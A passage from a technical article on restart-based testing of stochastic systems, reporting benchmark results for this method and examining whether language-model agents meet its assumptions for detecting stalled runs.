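| bluetooth | 143,291 | 4,548 | 4,637 | 2,425 |
| scale | 121 | 75 | 14,528 | 3,670 |
| crowds | 10 million | 61 | 199 | 101 |
| herman | 500,000 | 1 | 0 | timed out |
| gridworld | 309,327 | 404 | timed out | 26,361 |
| gridworld, second property | 309,327 | 152,127 | timed out | timed out |
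| large gridworld | 500 million | 4,883,449 | no result | no result |

Surprisingly, a tester often needs fewer steps despite seeing less. Esparza and Grande attribute this partly to f, which adapts the length of the runs to the size of the system. Where the older methods did better, it was by a factor of about two or three. On the large gridworld, the model checker Storm ran out of time before it had finished building the chain, while the restart test took about one step for every 100 states.

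These figures depend on a cutoff. Esparza and Grande stopped each run after a million steps without a restart, or up to 30 million for the gridworlds, and counted the latest restart as the last. They consider the chance of a further restart negligible in these models.

Their other experiments tested population protocols, in which identical, very simple agents must eventually settle on the right answer to a question about their starting configuration. In one faulty protocol, the restart test with c = 1 found starting configurations that fail, taking 13,645 steps on average. Peregrine, a checker built for population protocols, timed out on this protocol. Both tools found the fault in a second protocol.

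On a correct version of the first protocol, the tester gave up after 250 restarts without finding a counterexample, and Peregrine again timed out. Finding no counterexample is weak evidence of correctness, since a fault that affects one run in 1,000 has a 78 percent chance of not appearing in 250 runs. The fourth protocol is correct but extremely slow, so Esparza and Grande searched instead for a run that does reach agreement. The test found one after about 4.3 million steps.

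### What the tester has when time runs out

The guarantee concerns the last restart, but a tester never knows which one that is. In practice, Esparza and Grande stop when there has been no restart for a long time and return the current run as a candidate. The agent on that run may still finish. Suppose it is waiting for a server that has a one-in-a-million chance of coming back at each step. The agent will almost surely finish, but there is a 90 percent chance that it will still be waiting after 100,000 more steps.

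Restart tests don't measure how likely a candidate is to be a real case. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* addresses this with a monitor that finds the group of states in which the run now seems trapped and counts how often the run has left each one. If m is the smallest count and every transition in the system has probability at least p_min, the record is at least (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ times as likely under the chain seen so far as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. With p_min = 0.01, that factor is 2.7 when m = 100 and 152 when m = 500.

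This requires seeing every state and knowing p_min. Without p_min, there could always be an exit so unlikely that the run hasn't taken it yet, and the factor would never rise above 1. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such a bound a fairly light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are usually available. Nobody has a useful bound for a language model, because it can give some outputs an extremely small probability.

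Checkpoints can provide another kind of evidence about whether a run is stuck. *Markov Chains with Rewinding* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues, 2026) studies observers who can return a partly visible chain to any earlier point, not only to the start. In one example, two starting states look the same to anyone who only watches, but an observer who can rewind can tell them apart by running the chain for one step and then trying many continuations from there. The theorems assume the observer knows the chain, but a tester can borrow the idea. If a candidate has been silent for 10,000 steps, the tester can go back to a checkpoint early in the silence and run 100 continuations. If any of them finish the task, the agent wasn't yet stuck at that point. If none do, a stall is more likely, though not certain.

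### Which assumptions a language-model agent meets

The first assumption is that every restart returns the system to the same condition. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a program that needs locks on several variables and may deadlock. Restarting the program releases all its locks, and its chance of getting stuck depends only on which locks it holds, not on how often it has tried. Restarting a language-model agent clears its context, but it doesn't unsend emails or restore deleted files. If each run uses part of a shared quota, a later run will stall because the quota is gone, and the tester will have found a failure that the test caused. Notes that survive a restart can also hide a stall, for instance if the agent finds an earlier run's solution in them. A coding agent in a virtual machine comes close to meeting the assumption if the tester resets the whole machine each time, but an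 agent that deals with real customers doesn't.

The finite-state assumption is easier to satisfy, at least in theory. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is a Markov chain with roughly Tᴷ states. For GPT-3, the chain has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. It is finite, but too large for a bound in terms of R/P to have practical value.

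They also prove that every run of this chain ends up in the same group of states. The group contains every text that fills the window, because the model gives every token some probability. A bare model that generates text forever will therefore write the word "DONE" infinitely often with probability 1. If that word counted as done, the model would never stall in the strict sense, and the restart test would go on forever. The wait for "DONE" could still be far longer than anyone would accept. When Zekri and colleagues lowered the temperature (the setting for how random the output is) of a tiny model to 0.2, the chain hadn't settled into its long-run behavior after a million steps. At a temperature of 1, it settled in about 300. Real stalls are also possible, since many systems exclude unlikely tokens altogether and tools can fail permanently.

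An agent that keeps adding to its files, or works with an outside world that keeps changing, may have infinitely many states. The guarantee for stalls still holds. If stalled runs have probability p, there is some step T by which at least half of them have produced their last "done". Once f(n) exceeds T, each new run has at least a p/2 chance of never being restarted, and the tester restarts every run on which the agent keeps finishing. The argument requires only that the runs be independent and have the same probabilities. Finiteness matters for the bound on the number of steps, and for some other requirements. Suppose an agent violates a requirement by searching forever, but searches only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Sooner or later the second half of the run contains no search, so the tester wrongly rejects the run.

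The labels must also be correct. If the labeler keeps falsely reporting "done" during stalled runs, even rarely, the tester never stops restarting.

Finally, the system must not change between runs. If a provider updates the model during the test, the guarantee still applies from the next restart on, because f keeps growing, but the earlier runs no longer count. That is a problem when stalls are rare. At five seconds per step, the 200 million steps in the example above would take about 32 years. The runs are independent, so a tester could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in about 12 days. Starting with short blocks and lengthening them by two steps after every 100 restarts, instead of after each one, would cut the total to about two million steps if the agent stalls early. If it usually stalls late in a long job, the tester has to run each copy for that long, and the provider may have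 replaced the model before the test produces a candidate.
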